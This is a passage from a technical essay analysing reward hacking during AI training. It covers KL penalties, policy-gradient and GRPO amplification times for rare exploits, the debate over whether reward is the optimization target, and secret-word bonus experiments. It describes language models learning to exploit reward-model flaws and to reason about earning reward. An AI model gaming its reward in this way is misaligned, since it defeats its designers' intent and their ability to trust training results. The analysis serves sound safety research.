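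The policy constructed in the proof makes answers above some very high score t slightly more common. Suppose the original chance of a score above t is 1/t², as in one Pareto distribution. Raising this chance to 100/t adds at least 100 points to the average, because each of these answers scores at least t.

| Score t | Original chance of a higher score | New chance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
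| 1,000 | One in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | One in 100 million | 1% | 0.13 |
| 1 million | One in a trillion | 0.01% | 0.0017 |

As t rises, these answers become rarer, but the new policy has to produce them less often. The second effect is larger, so the divergence falls. With normally distributed rewards, by contrast, a divergence of 0.13 nats can raise the average reward by at most about half a standard deviation.

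Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Light tails are not enough without independence, and both conditions matter. Suppose the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large, unbiased, normally distributed errors on middling ones. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to middling answers with lucky errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline.

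They also tested whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. This is evidence only about common answers, because a flaw that occurs in one answer in a million would be absent from a sample of that size 98% of the time, however high its score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) presents a tail-based diagnostic for best-of-n and describes it as an audit that needs independent checks against the truth.

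### A bad policy can be close and still hard to find

One very high flaw can defeat a KL penalty even if the rest of the rewards are light-tailed. Suppose the original policy produces an exploit with probability q, and a new policy produces it with probability a but otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is

KL = a × ln(a/q) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)).

For a one-in-a-billion exploit that the new policy produces 1% of the time, the first term is 0.01 × ln(10⁷), or 0.161, and the second is −0.010. The total is about 0.15 nats, compared with 20.7 for a policy that always produces the exploit.

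Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence from the original policy, and that the exploit scores h points more than an average answer. Producing the exploit 1% of the time adds 0.01h to the reward and about 0.15β to the penalty, so it increases the objective whenever h is more than about 15β, or 1.5 points if β is 0.1. The penalty therefore does not rule out a high-scoring flaw, even one that the original policy would almost never produce.

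This calculation proves that a bad policy exists close to the original, but it involves no search. The formula does not include the number of samples, and it would be the same for a method that finds the exploit immediately and one that never finds it.

Best-of-n can rarely find an exploit that another policy with the same divergence produces often. With ten nats of divergence, a policy can produce a one-in-a-billion exploit 52% of the time. Best-of-60,000 also has a divergence of about ten nats, but it produces the exploit only 0.006% of the time. To reach 1%, best-of-n would need about ten million samples and 15 nats, a hundred times the minimum divergence for that rate, because it also shifts probability among all the other answers towards those with higher scores.

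Kwa and colleagues similarly say that the policies in their theorem are only one of many families that score well, and that which one training reaches depends on how training proceeds.

The paper's search for high-scoring text used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the reward model's score. After 1,000 rounds, which took about eight hours of computing, the best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's answers. The chat model's probability of writing that text was about 10⁻⁵⁸², so best-of-n would never have found it. But the text would make a poor exploit under a KL penalty, because producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

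### When a fully informed search turns harmful

The experiments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* involve no discovery, because Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised with value iteration, which works from a complete description of the states and rewards. They studied Markov decision processes, which model an agent moving between states, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

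One study drew two reward functions at random for each environment, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. It then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and later fell. The other experiments did not show this pattern, so even a fully informed search does not always make a faulty proxy harmful.

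Their explanation is geometric. One can represent a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function rises at a constant rate in one direction. A search that follows the steepest rise in the proxy at first moves straight in the proxy's direction, so the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90°. When the search reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the true reward may then fall.

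For example, suppose the proxy increases fastest to the east, and the true reward increases fastest 60° north of east. Each unit moved east adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. If the search then hits a wall running south-east, each unit moved along the wall adds 0.71 to the proxy but subtracts 0.26 from the true reward.

The slowing rise of the proxy can therefore serve as a warning. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the angle between the rewards is at most θ, the search can avoid any decline in the true reward by stopping once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its unobstructed rate. In the example, sin 60° is 0.87, so the search would stop at the wall. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it tends to stop the search too early, which lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires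 a reliable upper limit on the angle.

In this geometry, switching to an exploit 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by 1% of the exploit's advantage, however rare the exploit was before. An exact calculation therefore detects the slope towards every exploit at once, but a search that learns from samples cannot detect the slope towards an exploit until it has drawn that exploit.

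## Policy-gradient training on a rare high-reward output

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO make outputs more likely if they earn more than the policy's average reward. Even when computed exactly, the gradient towards a very rare exploit is small, and how long training takes to make the exploit common depends on how the method scales its steps.

### Three exact update rules

Suppose a policy has only two outputs, an exploit that earns a reward of 1 and an honest answer that earns 0. One adjustable number θ, the logit, sets the exploit's probability q:

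q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

Training starts with q at a small value p. The average reward equals q, and its slope with respect to θ is q(1 − q). The times below are an original calculation, not a published result. They assume exact slopes and very small steps. One unit of time is the number of steps whose sizes add up to 1, which is a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

Plain policy gradient moves θ at a rate equal to the slope. Because q changes by q(1 − q) per unit of θ, the exploit's probability grows at a rate of q²(1 − q)². Integrating from p to one half gives

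time = 1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p), or about 1/p.

A rough check gives the same answer. When q is 0.001, it grows by about a millionth per unit of time, and at that rate it would take 1,000 units to double. Growth speeds up as q rises, so the first doubling takes only about 500 units, the next about 250, and so on, for a total of roughly 1,000.

Many methods instead divide the advantage, which is an output's reward minus the average reward, by the standard deviation of the rewards. With these two outputs the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so θ moves at a rate of √(q(1 − q)), and

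time = 2(1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)), or about 2/√p.

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output probabilities, not by how much it changes θ. Here this amounts to dividing the slope by q(1 − q), so θ moves at a constant rate of 1, and

time = ln((1 − p)/p), or about ln(1/p).

The ratio of exploits to honest answers then grows exponentially, just as a fitter type spreads through a population without mutation.

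| Initial probability p | Plain policy gradient | Advantage divided by standard deviation | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,013 | 63 | 7 |
| One in a million | 1 million | 2,000 | 14 |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 63,000 | 21 |

The numbers are best compared within each column. Those in the same row are not directly comparable, because a sensible learning rate for one rule may be far too large or too small for another. If each output has its own logit, the numbers in the first two columns halve and those in the third stay the same.

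With plain policy gradient, most of the time an exploit takes to spread passes before anyone would notice it. If it starts at one in a thousand outputs, it takes 905 units of training time to reach 1% of outputs, another 95 to reach 10%, and only 13 more to reach half. An abrupt rise is therefore no evidence that the exploit first appeared shortly before.

The slope is also close to zero when the exploit makes up nearly all outputs, because in this example it equals the variance of the reward, which is small whenever one output dominates. If the designers corrected the reward when the exploit already made up 99.9% of outputs, plain policy gradient would need another 1,013 units to reduce its share to half. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs of the same effect in more general settings. One showed that a policy concentrated on an inferior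 output takes a long time to move away from it, and another that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's outputs similar scores.

The size of the exploit's advantage matters much less under the second rule, which divides by the standard deviation. If the honest answer earns 0.8 instead of 0, plain policy gradient takes five times as long because the slope is a fifth as steep. The standard deviation also falls to a fifth, so dividing by it cancels the change and the time stays at 63 units.

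### From exact slopes to samples

Real training has to estimate the slope from rollouts. When p is one in a thousand, about 999 of every 1,000 rollouts contain the honest answer, get no reward and leave θ unchanged under the plain rule. The remaining one raises θ by nearly a full step. The average update is the same as in the exact calculation, but it comes from rare, large changes.

The natural gradient loses most of its speed when it is estimated from sampled rollouts. If the exploit's probability p is 1/1,000, the constant average push of 1 would come from about one rollout in 1,000 with a push of 1,000, and the rest would have no push. The first exploit still takes 1/p rollouts to appear on average, and the update that follows could be large enough to wreck the network. Changing how steps are scaled does not shorten the wait for the first exploit if the rewards seen so far have not changed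 the policy.

GRPO, which served as the comparison method in the short-answer experiment, estimates the average and standard deviation from a group of answers:

1. Sample G answers to one prompt.
2. Score each answer.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Change the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

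If all G answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. If exactly one answer is an exploit that scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. The exploit's advantage is therefore

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1).

This is also the largest advantage GRPO can give any answer, however large its reward. The evolution strategy's z scores had the same limit.

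A group with one exploit raises θ by √(G − 1)/G, because training averages the push over all G answers. When Gp is far below 1, about a fraction Gp of groups contain an exploit, so the average push per group is

Gp × √(G − 1)/G = p√(G − 1).

This is proportional to p, as in plain policy gradient, so the 1/p law applies again. The 2/√p law applies only when groups are large enough to contain several exploits. The table shows results for a one-in-a-million exploit with a single prompt and very small steps.

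| Group size G | Advantage of a lone exploit | Average groups until the first exploit | Time until half of answers are exploits | Rollouts per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 | 125,000 | 378,000 | 3 million |
| 64 | 7.9 | 15,600 | 126,000 | 8 million |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32 million |

The last column is the fourth column multiplied by the group size. Dividing it by the learning rate gives the actual number of rollouts. Larger groups take fewer updates but more rollouts, because a single exploit has less influence on the average of a large group.

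The size of each step determines how the total wait divides between discovery and amplification. Suppose that each group with a lone exploit multiplies the exploit's odds by c. The first such group takes 1/(Gp) groups to appear on average, the second takes 1/c times as long, the third 1/c² times as long, and so on. The total is

1/(Gp) × c/(c − 1).

If c is 2, the whole process takes twice as long as the first discovery. If c is 1.1, it takes 11 times as long, so amplification accounts for most of the wait. A larger c also makes the timing less predictable. The standard deviation between runs is about 58% of the mean wait when c is 2, and 22% when it is 1.1. This is one reason two runs with the same settings can begin hacking at very different times.

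In practice, honest answers also differ in score. As an exploit gets rarer, it contributes less to the standard deviation, but the differences among honest answers contribute as much as before. If honest answers' scores have a standard deviation of s, and an exploit with probability p scores h points more than average, the average push is about ph/s when p is small enough. The wait is then proportional to 1/p even if the standard deviation is exact.

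Training on many prompts can greatly reduce the number of updates before an exploit appears, because all the prompts update the same network. If a batch has 128 prompts with eight rollouts each, an exploit that works on every prompt and has a one-in-a-million chance per rollout appears about once in 980 updates, compared with once in 125,000 for a single prompt with eight rollouts. The first discovery can then make the exploit more likely on other prompts, depending on how far the network generalises. The two-output model leaves out this effect, so it cannot predict the onset times that researchers have measured in real language models.

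### Stalling near a mediocre output

A third output can delay a rare one for much longer than 1/p. Shang and colleagues study policies in which each output has a list of features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. When the features of different outputs are unrelated, exact policy gradient changes each logit at the rate

probability of the output × its advantage.

Suppose the best output gets a reward of 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one gets 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all the others get −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so the best and mediocre outputs both have large advantages, 1.82 and 1.62 respectively. But the mediocre output is 100 times as common, so its logit rises about 89 times as fast. It comes to dominate the policy, and because probabilities must add up to one, the best output becomes even rarer than it was at the start.

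Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If the mediocre output earns the lowest possible reward, training gets close to the best reward in a time of order 1/p at most. If it earns a middling reward, the time is at least of order p^(−14/13) once p is small enough. The ratio between these two expressions reaches ten only when p is one in ten trillion, but the second is a lower bound, and the actual delay can be much longer.

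An original calculation for three outputs (one bad, one mediocre and one best) suggests a delay of order 1/p², where p is the best output's initial probability. Once the mediocre output dominates, the bad output's probability falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the training time. On a logarithmic scale, half of this fall comes from lowering the bad output's logit and half from raising the mediocre output's. Raising the mediocre logit also makes the best output rarer, so its probability falls roughly as p/√t. The best output begins to recover when it affects the average reward more than the bad output does. This happens when p/√t is comparable to 1/t, at a time of order 1/p². For a one-in-a-thousand output, that is around a million units of time instead of a thousand. With several equally likely bad outputs, the delay grows even faster as p shrinks, because each bad logit falls more slowly and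 the mediocre logit has to rise further.

Shang and colleagues were interested in cases where the best output is what the designers want. The same mathematics applies when the best-scoring output is an exploit and the mediocre one is honest, and stalling at the honest output then protects the designers from the exploit. But training can also stall on a common flaw with a middling proxy reward, even though an honest answer scores higher.

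*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety research group Geodesic, simulates a policy that can fail a task for no reward, attempt it honestly for an average reward of 0.8, or hack it for a reward of 1. The 0.8 represents a model that can solve 80% of its tasks. With exact gradients, the policy learned to hack if hacking and honest attempts started out equally likely. If hacking started out rare enough, the policy first learned to make honest attempts and switched to hacking only after much more training.

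Sampling made the results less predictable. From some starting points, repeated runs ended up with very different mixtures of honesty and hacking, depending on which outputs came up in the first few steps. Some policies learned to hack when an early sample contained the exploit, even though they stayed honest under exact gradients over the same amount of training.

Geodesic also proves that if two outputs share the highest reward, exact training always increases the ratio of the more common one to the rarer one. The logarithm of this ratio rises at a rate equal to their shared advantage times the difference between their probabilities. If two flaws both yield the highest reward, training in this model therefore favours the one the policy already exploits more often, and the other may never become common enough to notice.

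Averaging the reward over tasks hides a weakness in how stalling protects against hacking. A model that earns 0.8 on average may earn 1 on the tasks it can solve and 0 on the rest. An exploit earns no more than an honest solution on the solvable tasks. On the others, the policy has no honest reward to stall near, and in GRPO a single exploit in a group of G samples gets the maximum advantage, √(G − 1). Most of the pressure towards hacking would then come from the fifth of tasks that the model cannot solve.

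### Partial credit in GRPO

Shang and colleagues tested whether stalling also occurs in a real language model. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a full point for following both and nothing otherwise.

When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. When it initially followed both about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

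Partial rewards for blocks of ones made a hidden string far easier for an elitist search to find, because the search keeps every block it completes. A policy trained on partial credit can instead concentrate on answers that satisfy the easy condition, and so produce fewer that also satisfy the hard one. Whether a partial reward leads towards an exploit therefore depends on the search method as well as the reward.

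Initial probabilities do not fully explain how quickly the policy learns. Shang and colleagues also found pairs of instructions with very different initial probabilities where the policy learned both quickly with partial credit, even in cases where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Their theory offers one possible reason. If the features of the mediocre and best outputs point in similar directions, raising one output's logit also raises the other's, so the mediocre output need not be an obstacle. If the features point in opposite directions, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best output.

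### How long a rare error stays harmless

Another theorem by Shang and colleagues appears to make rare flaws almost irrelevant. Suppose that the proxy reward and the true reward differ only on a set of outputs with total initial probability p, and by at most Δ. They train one policy on each reward, from the same starting point and with exact gradients. The output distributions differ by at most ε throughout a training time T if

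p ≤ 2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T)).

Here ε is the largest difference in the probability of any set of outputs, and B is the largest norm of any feature vector. The theorem holds because each output's effect on the gradient is proportional to its probability, so a rare enough output has almost no effect even when the calculation includes it exactly.

The guarantee lasts only a short time. If B and Δ are 1 and ε is 1%, a one-in-a-billion flaw is certain to stay harmless for only 1.7 units. In the two-output example with a separate logit for each output, the same flaw would take about 500 million units to reach half of all outputs. The guaranteed time is so short because the theorem has to cover every arrangement of features, including those where training on common outputs also raises the flaw's logit. The theorem is good evidence that a rare error does little at first, but it provides almost no evidence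 about long training runs.

Shang and colleagues found little practical support for ignoring a reward model's rare errors. They trained four language models with 13 reward models and tried to predict which reward models would increase true reward the most, using another reward model's score as the true reward. Giving less weight to ranking errors on improbable answers did not consistently improve the predictions. They suggest that these errors were not the main reason ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the results poorly.

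### Following the slope of the proxy itself

These methods change the probabilities of outputs and need only the scores of the outputs they sample. Another kind of gradient search starts from one candidate and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. It can reach a candidate that random sampling would almost never produce.

An informal experiment compared this kind of search with selecting high-scoring points from a random sample. Two participants at a workshop trained a small neural network on random data and treated its output as the true reward. They then trained a second network of the same size on 50 points from the first and used it as the proxy. The comparison went as follows:

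1. Draw a million random points and record the proxy and true rewards of each.
2. Move the same points uphill on the proxy for 50 gradient steps, and record both rewards again.
3. Group the points from each set into narrow bands of proxy reward.
4. Compare the average true rewards of the two sets within each band.

The pair repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results. At the same proxy reward, the points that had moved uphill fairly consistently had lower true reward than the random ones. A gradient search follows slopes in both the true reward and the proxy's errors, so it can end up at points where an error has raised the proxy reward.

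Training the proxy to match the slopes of the true reward instead of its values reversed the result. The points that had moved uphill then had higher true rewards than random points with the same proxy reward. Gradient search therefore did worse in the first test because the proxy's slopes were inaccurate, not because gradients have this disadvantage in general.

As a check, they replaced the gradient search with choosing the best of 100 random points. This gave the same true reward as random sampling within each band, as it should, because selection by proxy reward alone cannot distinguish points with the same proxy reward. The experiment used tiny networks and an artificial true reward, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. It also compared true rewards at a fixed proxy reward, and did not measure how long either search takes to find a flaw.

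### Whether training seeks the highest reward

Alex Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* covers more than the limits of exploration. He describes reward as a signal that strengthens whatever produced it, and argues that the trained agent need not come to value reward itself.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training. But thoughts about pressing the button have never led to a reward, so in his view the robot has no reason to seize it.

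Turner argues that training can select agents for high reward without producing agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making them pursue fitness. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward.

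The argument is weaker for agents that plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A system with an accurate model of its environment can calculate that an action it has never tried would earn a large reward, and then take it. In 2023 Turner added a note saying that his essay addresses policy-gradient methods without such a model, including PPO.

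Critics have also argued that a policy with higher reward will eventually dominate, even if it starts out rare. The simplest models support this. In Geodesic's model, with exact gradients and unrelated outputs, training always converges to the highest reward if the corresponding output starts with a probability above zero, though this may take an extremely long, but finite, time.

Sampling breaks this guarantee. Turner uses the example of a StarCraft glitch that gives an enormous reward for a sequence of 300 precise actions. An agent could settle into its existing strategies so quickly that it never tries the sequence, however long it trains. The chance of this depends on the probability of finding the exploit in each rollout, summed over all rollouts. If that probability starts at one in a million and halves every 1,000 rollouts, the sum over an infinitely long run is about 0.0014, so the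 agent has about a 0.14% chance of ever succeeding. If the probability stayed at one in a million, the agent would eventually find the exploit.

The most serious difficulty for Turner's argument is pretraining, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. His robot learns about its reward only after its habits have formed, but a language model has read about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so it may reason about them in some of its first rollouts. Turner wrote in the original essay that he had not analysed this case, and he has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more plausible than he had thought. He still expects that ordinary training alone will not produce models that value the reward signal above everything else.

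*Physics of RL* (2026) models how reward-seeking reasoning could spread when it is rare at first. In some rollouts the model reasons about how to earn reward, and in the rest it relies on task-specific habits. The more often the model uses either approach, the faster its skill at that approach improves, and practice in one training environment can carry over to others. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a large enough advantage in skill or improves much faster than the habits do.

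Adding environments favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as task-specific habits do. A model that starts with a lower probability of reasoning about reward must then be trained in a greater variety of environments before this reasoning takes over. Plotted against the initial probability on logarithmic scales, the number of environments needed is close to a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the probability multiplies that number by roughly the same factor. On this account, diverse training could make up for an initial probability so low that reward-seeking would stay rare in a single environment.

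These simulations rest on strong assumptions. One is that improving at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help rollouts that do think about it. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that such assumptions are unrealistic and proposes tests on language models with known differences in skill. It also cites real training runs in which reasoning about reward emerged without anyone planting it, though such reasoning doesn't prove that a model values reward for its own sake.

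For ordinary loopholes, much of this disagreement is about the size of p. Turner's argument is strongest when an exploit needs a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions, because blind exploration may never produce it. The argument is much weaker when a pretrained model can propose the exploit and deliberately search for it, since the model may try it early in training.

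## Hidden words and biased judges in reinforcement learning

The waiting times calculated for policy-gradient methods apply to policies with two or three possible outputs. A real language model writes long answers, and training on one answer changes the probabilities of many others. To test how well an exploit's starting frequency predicts when it takes over, researchers can plant a flaw, count how often the model exploits it before training, and then train the model. Prime Intellect, a company that provides software and computing for reinforcement learning, reports experiments of this kind in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), in which a small model earned a secret bonus for using one particular word.

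### A secret bonus for one word

Most of the experiments asked for a short text on a topic such as the benefits of exercise, with up to nine requirements. For example, the text had to have exactly five sentences, no commas, and the word "energy" at least twice. The reward was

reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score.

The visible score depends on how many of the requirements the text meets. The hidden score is 1 if the text contains the secret word, usually "silver", and 0 otherwise. The weight w sets the size of the bonus for including the word. If w is 0.2, including the word raises the total reward as long as it lowers the visible score by less than 0.25.

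The model's instructions don't mention the bonus. Simple code can check for the word, so nobody has to judge whether the model has exploited the flaw. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion weights. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128. Prime Intellect says a run costs $0.64 and takes half an hour.

To study rarity, the team dropped the requirements and asked only for a story about an ancient forest. They trained the model separately on each of six secret words, which they picked by trial and error to range from natural to unnatural in such a story.

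| Secret word | Share of stories with the word at the start | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, because training amplifies any behaviour with a probability above zero, and rarity only slows this down.

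### How much six words can show

All six starting shares match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which is five batches of 128. If they were measured on that sample, "Tuesday" would have appeared in one story, "copper" in two, "ocean" in three and "midnight" in ten. Prime Intellect describes one run per word and mentions no repeats or error bars, so the evidence on rare words probably comes from three runs ("Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean") with six starting occurrences in total.

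One occurrence in 640 stories gives a 95% confidence interval for the true frequency of about one in 25,000 to one in 115. The intervals for "copper" and "ocean" overlap almost completely with this one, so the order of the three rarest words is also uncertain.

According to Prime Intellect, each doubling of the starting frequency reduces the wait by three to five steps when the frequency is above about 1%, and the relationship flattens below that. The first claim fits the table. "Forgotten" is 2.3 doublings more common than "midnight" and took seven fewer steps, or three per doubling. But below 1% the times change faster. "Midnight" is 1.7 doublings more common than "ocean" and took 26 fewer steps, or 15 per doubling. The times are flat only between "copper" and "ocean", which apparently differ by a single story. The claim about flattening makes more sense if it describes a graph with frequency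 on the vertical axis, where a long wait at low frequencies looks flat.

The amplification laws make different predictions for these words. Each prediction in the next table uses the exact formula for a two-output policy, scaled so that "midnight" takes the measured 18 steps.

| Word | Plausible true frequency | Measured steps | 1/p law | 2/√p law | ln(1/p) law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 6–10% | 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
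| Midnight | 0.8–2.9% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.1–1.4% | 44 | 56 | 33 | 23 |
| Copper | 0.04–1.1% | 45 | 84 | 41 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.004–0.9% | Over 100 | 165 | 58 | 28 |

The logarithmic law fits the two common words but not the rare ones. For "Tuesday" to take 100 steps under this law, its true frequency would have to be about one in ten billion, and a word that rare would almost never appear in 640 stories. The other two laws can both fit the rare words if those words' true frequencies differ from the measured ones by amounts that are plausible with such small counts. The 1/p law fits "forgotten" poorly.

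The training software gives some reason to expect the 1/p law. According to the documentation for Prime Intellect's trainer, the default advantage is a score minus the group's average, without division by the standard deviation. Prime Intellect's earlier guide, *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, gives that division as an example of a custom setting. However, the report on the hidden words does not name the algorithm, and the optimiser that turns slopes into weight changes may also rescale the steps.

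The words differed in more than frequency. Training on "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model told. The share of stories with "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Prime Intellect interprets this as a shift from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. Training on "copper" caused almost no such changes, since a forest story can easily include a copper key or copper-coloured leaves. So "Tuesday" may have taken more than twice as long as "copper" partly because the model had to change more of the story around it.

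In the runs with "silver", the share of answers containing the word stayed close to zero at first, then rose to about half over roughly 20 steps. Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden score across answers peaked within two steps of the share passing 50%. It acknowledges that this follows from the arithmetic, since the variance for a share q is q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half. When 1% of answers contain the word, the variance is only 4% of its maximum, so it gives little early warning.

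### From one in 640 to one in a billion

If "Tuesday" really appeared in one story in 640, then with 128 stories per step it would turn up about once every five steps, or about 20 times in a run, even if its frequency never rose. The experiment therefore measures how long an exploit takes to spread when the model already produces it, and provides almost no information about how long a new exploit takes to appear.

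An exploit with a one-in-a-billion chance per answer would appear in about one in 78,000 runs of this size. If that chance stayed constant, the first occurrence would take 7.8 million steps on average. At the speed and price of the original runs, that many steps would take about four and a half years and cost about $50,000.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a matching lower bound for GRPO on a prompt with one correct and one incorrect response. The average wait for any improvement is at least 1/(bp) updates, where p is the correct response's starting probability and b is the number of samples per update. The same theorem covers a method that adds guided responses, which can succeed when unguided ones fail. With suitable guidance, its learning time grows only in proportion to ln(1/p). The same mathematics applies if the rewarded response is an exploit, so any source of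 examples of the exploit could remove most of the wait.

Prime Intellect's own account of hacking requires the hidden score to vary between answers in a batch. An exploit that never appears does not meet this condition. Requiring only that the exploit have a probability above zero is very weak, because a language model usually gives every next word some probability. If that were enough in practice, training would eventually amplify every rewarded string of words, including ones that would take longer than the age of the universe to sample.

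Training can make a rare action even rarer. In the games described in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a key usually works, but the rule sometimes changes and the agent should switch to a hammer. Most winning games used the key, so training mainly strengthened that choice. When the switch was rare, training cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half. Unlike a secret word, the hammer does not always raise the reward, but the result still contradicts the general claim that training amplifies anything with a probability above zero.

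The hidden-word runs do support a narrower warning against dismissing a flaw in the reward just because the exploit appears in only one or two of several hundred sampled answers. "Copper" was about that rare and took over within 45 steps.

### Competition with the visible task

The six forest runs had no list of requirements to compete with the bonus. In other runs, the secret word was "silver", and Prime Intellect varied how the nine requirements counted towards the visible score.

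| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half of the answers had the word |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only for meeting every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Full credit for meeting any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

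Prime Intellect explains the differences as competition between gradients. Each answer provides very little training information, roughly whether it was better or worse than the group's average. When the model can still improve on the visible task, that task determines most of the weight changes. When the visible score is at its maximum or out of reach, all answers score about the same on it, and the bonus accounts for nearly all the remaining differences in reward.

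This explanation needs more detail, because under plain policy gradient the two parts of the reward do not compete. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a steep visible score does not change the hidden score's average contribution to the update. Dividing by the standard deviation of the reward would make them compete. Suppose the word adds 0.2 to the reward and appears in 10% of answers, which on its own gives a standard deviation of 0.06. If the visible part of the reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, the total is about 0.21, and the word's advantage falls to 29% of what it was. If the runs used the trainer's default setting, something else must have slowed the word's spread. The word may have lowered the visible score by displacing useful words, or training on the requirements may have made the word less likely.

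The evidence for competition is suggestive, but it apparently comes from one run per setting. If the settings made no difference, the three runs with a flat visible score would come before the other two by chance one time in ten. The team also tested prompts, and the version with no added instructions took off at step 64. If this was the same task as the average over all requirements, which took 58 steps, chance alone can shift the timing by at least six steps. That is more than the gap between steps 47 and 51, but much less than the gap between steps 38 and 77. The two slower runs also do not fit the simplest version of the theory, because the visible score rose more with all the requirements than with seven, yet the word took over sooner.

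Prime Intellect tried to block the exploit by adding a requirement that no word contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver", but this made the model adopt the word more readily. The team's explanation is that many English words contain a "v", so the new requirement was hard to meet and limited how far the visible score could rise. The penalty may also have been too small. If the visible score is an average over ten requirements, failing one lowers it by 0.1, and the bonus outweighs that loss whenever w is above about 0.09. If an answer already contains another word with a "v", adding "silver" doesn't lower the visible score any further.

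Easy tasks do not always encourage hacking. In a coding environment, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that easier training data slowed hacking and lowered its final rate, even when training ran for twice as long. The results probably differ because the secret word earns a bonus on top of full marks, while a coding exploit usually replaces an honest solution and earns no more reward than that solution would, so it has no advantage on problems the model can solve.

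Instructions about the exploit also changed its timing. Prime Intellect told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, without mentioning silver. In a second condition, it said the model could optimise for any scoring pattern.

| Instruction | One-billion-weight model | Three-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Step 64 | Step 66 |
| Avoid metals and metallic colours | Step 41 | Step 53 |
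| Any scoring pattern is allowed | Step 51 | Not within 100 steps |

The team suggests that mentioning metals makes related words more likely, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. If so, the instruction simply raised the exploit's starting frequency. Counting "silver" in the untrained model's answers with and without the instruction would test this. The effect of permission differed between the two models, but with only one run per condition, the difference could be due to chance.

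A word bonus can also arise by accident, as one for mentioning goblins did in OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the personality's instructions as with them, although only answers with the instructions earned the reward. A reward given in one setting can therefore make an exploit more common in another setting where it was very rare.

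### Two judges and four biases

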